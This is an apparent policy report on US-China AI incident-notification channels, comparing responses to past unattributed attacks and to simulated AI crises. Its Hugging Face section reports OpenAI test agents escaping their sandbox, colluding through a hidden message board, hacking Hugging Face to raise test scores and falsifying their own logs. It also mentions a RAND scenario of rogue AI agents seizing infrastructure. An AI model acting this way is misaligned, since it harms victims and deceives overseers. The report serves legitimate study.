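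On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China has long wanted to reopen that subject. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026) cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Washington also intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

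China had reasons to hesitate. Before the talks, a social media account affiliated with its state broadcaster warned that discussing AI safety could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Trump was not promising much either. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on the morning of his White House meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

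The United States and China announced an agreement on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. In the White House version, the countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI means "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version says "AI incidents". Both texts also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits. Another exchange is due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

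Neither passage defines an incident or mentions non-state actors. The clearest evidence that non-state actors were on the agenda is Bessent's statement that his talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological threats (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). China's official account of the White House meeting included jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). That phrase could cover an operation by a foreign intelligence service as well as a criminal attack.

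The two governments could easily disagree about what to report. Brown writes that China's spy chief had recently warned of AI-driven "cognitive" warfare against the government. Chinese officials might treat a flood of fake videos attacking the Communist Party as an emergency, while American officials might see it as a free speech issue. If China sent an alert each time, American officials might stop treating alerts as urgent.

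### Whether the channel works yet

There is no public sign that a US-China channel for AI incidents exists yet. A week after the summit, Bessent still told Axios that he "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. On 10 November he said the two countries were planning the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, no public document specified who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The details may exist in private, but a frightened company or a third country would find it hard to use a channel that nobody has announced.

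Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum guardrails. Trump gave no details about the guardrails, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

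The one concrete result Bessent named afterwards was that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a promise might slow a mistaken retaliation, but it would not help either government learn who had attacked a power grid. There seems to be no public report that the separate November exchange on AI took place, unless the leaders' own conversation counted as that exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

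The military channels were more developed. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). In September the two governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a blackout began tomorrow, officials would probably have to use these older channels, whose staff are unlikely to know much about AI models.

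Bessent has described the planned AI channel as a way for either government to give prompt notice of a serious incident involving "its" models. That works for a laboratory accident, because the laboratory's government can find out first, but it works badly if a gang in a third country attacks American hospitals with a Chinese open-weight model. If the wording is kept, the United States would not clearly have a reason to send an alert, since the model was not American, and China might not know that there was anything to report.

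Bessent has also called some Chinese models dangerous because people can download them without guardrails, and says attackers are using them. An American official who hears this often enough might treat an attacker's use of a Chinese model as evidence of Chinese involvement, even though the model's developer could have known nothing about the attack.

### Three designs for an AI channel

Researchers have proposed ways to fill some of these gaps. Ruhl, who managed a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, wanted an AI hotline covering civilian and military systems, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines. His model was the American-Soviet agreement of 1971. Each side could also announce major training runs and new military AI systems in advance to reduce surprises.

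Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings of several specialist groups, with a coordinating group to oversee them. The groups would agree on definitions, exchange information, write procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. They would include technical officials and people from industry and from military and civilian cybersecurity. In a crisis, engineers would be more likely to trust logs from counterparts they had already met several times. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking.

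Godek and Elmgren's example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which naval officers discuss safety at sea. The talks still take place. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and set an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). But China cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest against Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024, so even a long-lasting dialogue can be unavailable in a crisis.

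Elmgren and Koh describe a smaller channel that could be part of such a dialogue. It would carry only technical facts about urgent incidents, and using it would be voluntary. Civilian agencies would run it because military links are more vulnerable to political disputes. They suggest that the State Department run the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. Routine exchanges between emergencies would keep the staff in practice.

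| | Ruhl | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A new hotline, or new rules for old ones | Regular meetings with specialist groups | A narrow channel for technical notices |
| Military AI | Included | Included, partly through defence channels | Not the focus, and civilian agencies run it |
| Use after a non-state attack | Leaders can talk within minutes | Specialists already know one another | Technicians can exchange evidence |
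| Main weakness | Either side can ignore it | Either side can cancel meetings | It may close once someone blames a state |

The designs are compatible, and Elmgren co-wrote two of them. If the governments could build only one soon, the narrow channel seems best suited to a non-state attack because it explicitly covers misuse by non-state actors and requires the least political trust. Elmgren and Koh rely on the two governments seeing roughly equal danger, because otherwise China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has before.

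A channel's usefulness also depends on what each government knows. Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has good domestic arrangements for reporting AI incidents. An American official could be on the line within a minute and still have nothing to report, because the company involved had not yet told the government.

### An attack that may or may not be a state's

Elmgren and Koh would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere, and they do not want the narrow channel used for attribution. Because of the qualifier "clearly", the channel could handle an unexplained attack at first, but difficulties would arise a few hours later, when investigators begin to suspect someone.

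Suppose that American power companies lose control of their equipment at dawn, and by nine o'clock investigators have traced the commands to servers in Chengdu, China. American technicians use the channel to ask for the logs. At noon an intelligence agency tells the president, with moderate confidence, that a Chinese ministry directed the attack. Because the channel excludes state-directed attacks, the two governments would now have to handle the incident through another mechanism, which might well be a hotline that Chinese leaders have refused to answer before.

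If the agency is wrong and someone in a third country hijacked the servers, the proof is still in Chengdu, but American officials have stopped asking for it. Chinese officials notice the silence, guess the reason and start preparing for retaliation. An attacker who planted false evidence would only have to make the attack look state-directed for an afternoon, even if the president was never convinced.

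There are good reasons for the exclusion. If officials used the channel to accuse each other, it would soon fail as the defence line has. A guilty government could also learn from the victim's questions how much the victim knew, and tailor its lies accordingly. These reasons justify keeping accusations out of the channel, but they don't require the technicians to stop talking.

A better rule might assign each message, rather than each incident, to a channel. Times, internet addresses, malicious code samples and the state of a particular server would stay in the technical channel, whoever was under suspicion. Leaders and diplomats would argue about blame on a separate line. The two governments could promise to keep answering technical questions for at least 72 hours after either accused the other. The victim would share only what it was willing to show a suspect, so a guilty government would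 gain little.

The separation between technical findings and attribution would never be perfect. "Someone abroad was controlling these computers" is a technical finding, but it is also a claim of innocence. Chan's proposed hotline is meant to let the two sides clarify where an attack came from, which is very close to attribution. Under the rule suggested here, technicians would supply the evidence for that conversation, and their leaders would decide who was responsible.

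### What Chan, O'Hanlon, Qi and Zheng would add

A hotline is one of three measures Chan proposes in the Brookings-Tsinghua essays. Another is for the two countries to agree on common safety guidelines for cyber, chemical and biological uses of AI models. Without them, an attacker can pick whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Guidelines would do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

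Chan also proposes sharing information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including their prompts, patterns of behaviour and likely aims. This could save hours in a crisis. For example, a Chinese company might recognise an attacker it had banned the week before, and its records might show that he was a criminal acting alone. Chan points out that the two countries have previously cooperated, to a limited extent, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

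Information about attackers is sensitive, though. A list of prompts that defeated a model's safeguards would also show others how to defeat them. Some suspects may also work for the government that receives the information. If American officials had sent Beijing everything known about the Hunan group, whose targets matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, they might have warned the hackers' own employer. Chan himself has since suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

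Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings scholar, supports Chan's ideas but doubts that they will be enough. Computers and biological laboratories are harder for arms inspectors to find than missile silos and reactors because they are not large or distinctive. Governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon sees more promise in checking customers who want to make DNA and in having scientists watch for suspicious work among their colleagues.

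O'Hanlon thinks such efforts will probably work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist. Preventing attacks may require a shared purpose, but a hotline does not. Washington and Moscow had very little shared purpose in 1963, yet they set one up because both feared an accidental war.

Qi takes a more modest approach and wants cooperation to focus on specific dangers, proceed in small steps and leave room for countries to develop their economies with AI. Each government could adopt its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in parallel. Regulators and research institutes could hold limited technical exchanges, and unofficial groups could work through hypothetical crises together. The two governments would not have to agree about Taiwan or chip exports first. The risk is that small steps take years, and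 AI models may improve faster than the two countries can build trust.

Zheng agrees that the two countries should start, partly because keeping dangerous tools from criminals does not require either to limit its own AI. But he thinks their cooperation is far from enough. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists by controlling scarce materials, making each state police its own companies and treating nuclear terrorism as unacceptable. But AI models are cheap and easy to copy, and an attacker can use whichever system has the loosest rules, wherever it is. Zheng therefore wants any American-Chinese understanding on "red lines" to spread to other countries through regional bodies and the United Nations.

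### What other countries would be told

The September texts contain no commitments to other countries. Elmgren and Koh defend a two-country channel because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and because a channel with fewer members needs less coordination and has fewer competing agendas. They would allow more countries to join later. Until then, another government whose hospitals had stopped working might hear from the United States, China, both or neither. If it heard from both, they might name different suspects.

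In one of Ruhl's scenarios, a laboratory in a third country trains an advanced AI that begins gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. China notices and calls the United States, and the two may have only minutes to act. But the government with legal power over the laboratory is not on the call. Unless China or the United States has a good contact in the third country, they could spend those minutes discussing a system that that country's police could switch off.

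According to Roytburg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should begin with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and eventually build a global alert system. A consultant quoted by Sedensky thought the American-Chinese mechanism could set a precedent for other countries. China has also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 member states but no major Western democracies. If that body and America's allies each built an alert system, they might issue separate warnings about the same attack without a shared account of what had happened.

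Many countries also worry about losing access to the technology. Pakistan, a founding member of China's organisation, told the Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". This access can matter in an emergency. The head of Hugging Face told the same meeting that when his team used American models to fight off OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked them, so the team turned to an open model from China. A smaller country under attack might need the same choice of models, and an agreement between the United States and China to restrict open models could remove it.

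Washington and Beijing could agree in advance on some rules for sharing information with other countries without admitting them to the channel. Cybersecurity teams already use a system called the Traffic Light Protocol to label messages by how widely the recipient may share them. The AI channel could use similar labels, with a presumption that any country under attack receives the technical facts within an hour or two. The two powers could send these facts through existing contacts between national cyber teams or through the UN directory. They could withhold details of a software flaw until engineers had fixed it, since widely shared details may also reach other attackers. They could also keep their theories about the culprit to themselves, because a hospital in Brazil can block a malicious address without knowing who is behind it.

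## Who took charge when past attacks had no known state behind them

Responders have often had to start work without knowing who was behind an attack, as they did after the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, the 2001 anthrax letters, the computer worms Conficker and WannaCry, and two incidents involving AI in 2026. These cases can be compared by who noticed the danger, who led the response, what stopped the harm, and how long attribution took.

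### Nerve gas on the subway and anthrax in the post

On the morning of 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Fourteen people eventually died and more than 5,000 sought medical care. Passengers and station staff noticed first, because people were collapsing on the platforms. Emergency calls came from many stations, and for a while nobody knew they had a single cause.

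The fire service's first test pointed to the wrong chemical. The police identified sarin about three hours after the attack, and some doctors learned this from television. A doctor in another city, who had treated victims of a smaller sarin attack the year before, recognised the symptoms from news reports and contacted Tokyo hospitals with advice. Police, firefighters, hospitals and the subway company each ran their own part of the response, with nobody in overall charge during the first hours.

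The death toll could have been much higher. The cult had made the sarin in a hurry and released it crudely. Station staff helped clear it from the trains, and two of them died.

The police quickly attributed the attack to the cult because they already suspected it and were planning to search its premises. They searched them two days after the attack and arrested the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, in May. They had been much slower after the earlier attack, in Matsumoto in June 1994. For months, detectives suspected a local man who had called for help that night and whose wife was in a coma. If they had traced that attack to the cult sooner, the Tokyo attack might not have happened.

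In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. At the beginning of October, a hospital doctor in Florida was the first to suspect anthrax in a patient. The US health secretary said publicly that the man had drunk from a stream, suggesting that the infection might be natural.

The FBI led the criminal investigation, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) led the medical response. On 15 October a Senate aide opened one of the letters, and people nearby soon received antibiotics. The Washington sorting centre that had handled the letter stayed open for six more days because health officials did not expect spores to escape from a sealed envelope. Two of its workers died. Antibiotics probably saved others, but the attack ended mainly because the attacker stopped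 sending letters.

The FBI took about seven years to attribute the anthrax letters. It spent much of that time investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with them and later received a settlement worth about $5.8 million. In 2008 investigators decided that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010. A year later, a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

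The letters were also a kind of false flag, since they carried slogans that suggested an Islamist author. In October 2001 ABC News wrongly reported that the spores contained an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme. The United States never retaliated for the letters. But in 2003, while the FBI was still investigating the wrong man, Secretary of State Colin Powell used them at the UN Security Council to illustrate the danger of Iraq's supposed anthrax stocks.

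### Two computer worms

In November 2008, security researchers noticed Conficker, a worm, or program that copies itself from one computer to another without help. It infected millions of Windows computers, including some at Britain's Ministry of Defence and at hospitals in Sheffield.

Volunteers led the response to the Conficker worm. In early 2009, independent researchers, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed what became the Conficker Working Group. Infected computers checked a list of web addresses for instructions, and the list changed every day. The volunteers worked out the list in advance and took control of the addresses before the worm's makers could use them. One volunteer paid for some of the first addresses with his own credit card.

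When the makers expanded the list to 50,000 addresses a day, the group had a few weeks to persuade address registries in more than 100 countries to help. It had no legal power over the registries. The group's review, *Lessons Learned*, judged that it had kept the makers from using their network but had failed to clean the millions of computers that were still infected. Members also complained that governments had given them little help.

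Nobody seems to have been convicted of writing the Conficker worm. The closest anyone came to attributing it was in 2011, when Ukrainian police acted against a fraud ring that had used it.

WannaCry, ransomware that locked files and demanded payment, spread in May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues estimated that it cost Britain's National Health Service (NHS) £92 million and about $8 billion worldwide. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

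Staff whose screens had locked were the first to notice the attack. Private companies and the National Cyber Security Centre, then only a few months old, led the early response in Britain. Britain's National Audit Office later found that it had not been immediately clear who should lead the NHS's response, because the NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack. Some hospitals reported the attack to the local police. Others switched off unaffected systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time.

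A lone researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the spread that evening. He found an unregistered web address in the worm's code and bought it to study the infection, not knowing that the worm would stop spreading if the address responded. In December, seven months after the attack, the American and British governments formally blamed a group linked to North Korea.

WannaCry therefore supports the view that a big attack often has a state behind it. It also supports the emergency planners who think the cause makes little difference to most of the work, since hospitals could reopen without knowing that North Korea was responsible.

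Relying on such a simple remedy next time would be risky. Every copy of a worm follows the same instructions, so finding one flaw can be enough to disable them all. But AI agents can switch methods when one fails, and two groups of them may not share a weakness that a volunteer could find.

### How two companies worked out who had attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to score better on the test. The break-in was not a catastrophe and did not begin as an attack by a malicious group, but it is a useful case because Hugging Face had no idea who the attacker was.

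OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the tests, and they advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that agents had caused, makes repairs and restarts the tests |
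| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face has detected the intrusion, shut the attacker out and told law enforcement, and it publishes an account |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies compare notes and realise that they are investigating the same incident |
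| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Hugging Face led its own defence. Its detection system used a language model to separate real warnings from noise. Other AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken people days. But the analysis did not identify the attacker. On 16 July the company could not tell whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards defeated.

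OpenAI found the answer by accident while investigating the alert of 19 July. Its staff came across passwords and access keys belonging to Hugging Face and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. It had also seen the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its evidence.

Attribution therefore took four days from Hugging Face's announcement, and about nine from the start of the break-in. That was very fast, but it depended on the attack coming from a company that investigated itself and admitted what it found, which a criminal gang would not have done. Each company had half of the evidence, and they shared it without a government order.

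OpenAI said in its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but it could suggest that OpenAI caught the attack on Hugging Face. According to KQED, Hugging Face had ended the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection. Reuters, cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), reported that OpenAI noticed only well after someone had alerted the FBI.

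The victim could protect itself, but only OpenAI could stop the attack at its source by ending the tests. After 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained control of a research cluster six days later. OpenAI did not know until 19 July that it needed to end the tests.

OpenAI had missed several chances to find out sooner. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen an agent using it in May. If those leaders had known, they might not have restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

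In June, OpenAI staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also specifying who may decide to halt a system, isolate it or notify victims. So even inside one company, with one chief executive and its own halt system, it had not been clear enough who should take charge.

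### Who investigated OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what its agents had done. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

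For their investigation, the researchers spent only six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the company could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of their work. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, so they did not address who should have acted earlier. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

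In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions, although only on a small scale. They did this to fool the test's scoring system, not investigators. But it matters for attribution because a government that suspects a rival may ask for this kind of record, and an innocent company could unknowingly hand over logs that its own agents had altered.

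Wijk and colleagues also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Investigators of a larger attack would have more evidence to read in less time.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A president deciding whether to blame another country would need the narrower kind. Even the companies' own accounts took time. When Fortune (2026) covered the case in late July, Hugging Face had published a detailed report, but OpenAI was still promising to say more. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

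Governments mostly got involved later, to hold OpenAI accountable. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama opened an investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

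Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The two positions are compatible, since a problem that every laboratory knows about is foreseeable. The court will have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions against it.

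The European Union has moved more cautiously. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that officials were looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. The European Commission asked the companies for details, including whether their agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It could open formal proceedings that month or in January, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during internal tests, so lawyers dispute whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Five months after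 the break-in, the Commission, the EU's main AI regulator, had not established whether it had authority over such a case.

### PHP2Shell and the race to repair

The other AI case of 2026 was a near miss. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

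Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would work out how to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

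This incident began with people trying to make websites safer, and it was not a catastrophe either. PHP's developers could publish a fix but could not make anyone install it, so each organisation had to decide whether to stay open, with some harm to its users. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation had staff who could judge the danger quickly, but a small clinic might have had nobody to make that decision for its website.

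No major attack was reported, so nobody had to attribute one. It is hard to know whether the precautions prevented mass attacks. Large sites may have closed in time, the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared, or few attackers may have tried.

### The pattern across the cases

| Case | Who noticed | Who led | What stopped the harm | Time to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin, 1995 | Passengers and station staff | Police, fire service, hospitals and subway company, each for its own part | The release ended and staff cleared the trains | Two days to the first raids |
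| Anthrax letters, 2001 | A hospital doctor | FBI for the crime, CDC for the illness | The attacker stopped, and antibiotics protected those exposed | About seven years |
| Conficker, 2008–09 | Security researchers | A volunteer working group | Volunteers took over the addresses the worm needed | Over two years, and incomplete |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Staff at the victims | Companies and national cyber agencies | A lone researcher bought a web address | Seven months |
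| Hugging Face, 2026 | The victim's detection system | The victim, then OpenAI for its own systems | The victim shut the agents out, and OpenAI ended the tests | Four days after disclosure |
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | Researchers using AI | PHP's developers, with each site deciding for itself | Fixes and temporary restrictions, and perhaps luck | No major attack to attribute |

In every case, the alarm came from people close to the harm (a doctor, a station worker or a company's security team) rather than from an intelligence agency or an international body.

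Those who took charge mostly controlled what needed fixing. Hugging Face could rebuild its own servers, and the address registries could block Conficker's addresses, but no one had authority over the whole response. This worked tolerably well but failed where one organisation's decision depended on another's knowledge, as at the Washington sorting centre and in the hospitals that waited for advice about WannaCry.

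The immediate harm also ended, or was under control, before anyone had reliably identified who was responsible. This is good evidence that responders can limit damage without knowing the culprit. Attribution still matters, though. Members of Aum Shinrikyo who were still at large tried to release poison gas at another Tokyo station in May 1995, and the police needed to know whom to arrest to prevent a worse attack.

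Investigators identified the attacker quickly when the police already had a suspect or the responsible party came forward. Otherwise it took them between several months and several years, and the FBI and the Matsumoto police each harmed an innocent man by pursuing him first. Wrongly blaming a government could start the kind of conflict that Johnson describes, and only the anthrax case came close to testing that risk.

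### Whether crises strengthen the institutions that already exist

Wilkinson and colleagues compare WannaCry with two much larger events, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that crises mostly give power to institutions that already exist. If they are right, leadership after an AI catastrophe should be decided before it happens.

The financial crisis is their clearest example. Central banks and finance ministries led because they had money, expertise and emergency powers. The G20, a group of major economies, became the main forum for economic cooperation. Governments also set up the Financial Stability Board to replace an older forum. The crisis hit all the major economies at once, and experts broadly agreed on how it was spreading. Poorer countries suffered too but had little say in the new rules.

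WannaCry strengthened national bodies but not an international one, because no comparable one existed. Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies, and the National Cyber Security Centre gained standing from its performance.

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, but governments chose their own responses. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, while China imposed strict quarantines. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from about 19 million to 36 million. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the poor response to a weakened WHO that could not enforce anything, distrust of experts, and a dispute over the origin of the virus that turned into a search for someone to blame.

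The cases before AI mostly fit the finding. After the Tokyo attack, Japan made it easier for its regional police forces to investigate outside their areas. After the September 11 attacks, the United States created the Department of Homeland Security, but largely by combining existing agencies. In the Hugging Face case, California's attorney general turned to the old law of public nuisance, and the European Commission turned to powers that had just come into force under the AI Act.

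However, the finding is hard to disprove, because almost any outcome would fit it if a reorganised body counts as an existing one. The Financial Stability Board and the Department of Homeland Security, for example, had new names but were largely reorganised from existing bodies. These cases do support a stricter claim, that governments rarely build a capable body from nothing during a crisis.

The WHO had decades of experience and legally binding rules, yet it could not lead the COVID-19 response in 2020, and it still cannot command governments. An AI security institute with no authority over companies might do no better.

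The response to the Conficker worm suggests that informal networks can handle an emergency well without leaving the next responders better prepared. The Conficker working group formed only after the worm appeared and had no budget or mandate, but it did most of the important work. It could do so because its members already knew one another and the address registries were in place. No lasting institution took over its work, and eight years later the NHS still didn't know who should lead the response to WannaCry.

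A crisis may also strengthen the wrong institution. When nobody knows who is responsible, governments tend to turn to the bodies with the most staff and money, which in many countries are the armed forces and intelligence services. These might be good at finding an attacker, but they would be a poor choice to decide which AI service a hospital can do without, and rival governments would be unlikely to trust their evidence.

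### Why these cases may look better than the next one

None of the six attacks and near misses overwhelmed the countries involved, and several stayed small because of something the attacker did or failed to do. Aum Shinrikyo made poor sarin, the anthrax attacker stopped posting letters, and Conficker's makers never used their network to destroy anything. WannaCry contained an off switch. OpenAI's agents were trying to raise their test scores, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity fell partly because many of their runs had ended.

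An attacker who wanted to cause as much harm as possible would be less likely to help in these ways. Better AI could also prevent some of the mistakes. The former Boko Haram members who described using AI to improve their explosives and tactics were trying to correct mistakes of this kind.

Even a random sample of six cases would be weak evidence. If responders failed to contain two attacks in every five, they would still contain six in a row almost 5% of the time. These cases are not a random sample, since they are famous partly because people could reconstruct them afterwards. The selection also leaves out some successes, because an attack that the police or a security team stops early may never become public. That omission makes responders look worse than they are, but it is little evidence of how they would cope with something much larger.

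Only the financial crisis and the pandemic reached a much larger scale. In the financial crisis, a small group of institutions took charge and the major economies followed. In the pandemic, each country led its own response and governments argued over who was to blame. A catastrophe caused by an unknown group would probably be more like the pandemic, because its origin would be disputed and it would harm some countries more than others. Responders might also face an attacker who was still active, which did not happen in either earlier event.

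## Crisis exercises and expert surveys

No government has yet had to manage such a catastrophe, so researchers have asked officials and experts to rehearse one. In exercises published since 2025, more than twenty groups, mostly in the United States, have worked through a simulated AI crisis or deadly cyberattack. They debated whom to blame, whom to contact and what to shut down.

### How a tabletop exercise works

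In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials and decide what to do as the organisers reveal events. RAND calls its version "The Day After" and has used it for decades, first to study the spread of nuclear weapons. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an early series on cyber conflict, in which players faced a confrontation with Iran over Saudi Arabia. RAND ran the exercise six times in the first half of 1995 and revised it along the way.

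The current series is about advanced AI. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on the first events, and they debate what to recommend. In the second turn, the facts change, usually for the worse, and the facilitator asks the players to review their earlier choices.

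Each session takes two hours and requires no preparation, so busy officials can take part. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That works out at 13 or 14 people per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

A crisis exercise can show what experienced people ask first, which options they think they have, and where they find that nobody has the information or power they need. Because the organisers decide what happens next, it can't establish how likely the event is or whether a decision would have worked.

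RAND's note-takers also look for capabilities and "playbooks" (plans prepared in advance) that the players wish they had. Anyone who looks for such gaps will find some, so one group's requests are weak evidence. Requests are stronger evidence when every group asks for the same thing, or when players with similar jobs ask for incompatible things.

### Four groups and a cyberattack of unknown origin

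*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND crisis exercise, which began in the spring of 2025. The scenario opens with a massive cyberattack that nobody can attribute. The attack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

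In the first turn, the players were in much the same position as a government after an attack by a non-state actor, although the scenario ends with a loss of control rather than a crime. Their suspects were terrorists, China and a rogue AI agent. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected each, so the leading suspect is unknown, but China's possible involvement was prominent enough to appear in the title of the first issue they list.

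What the players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected.

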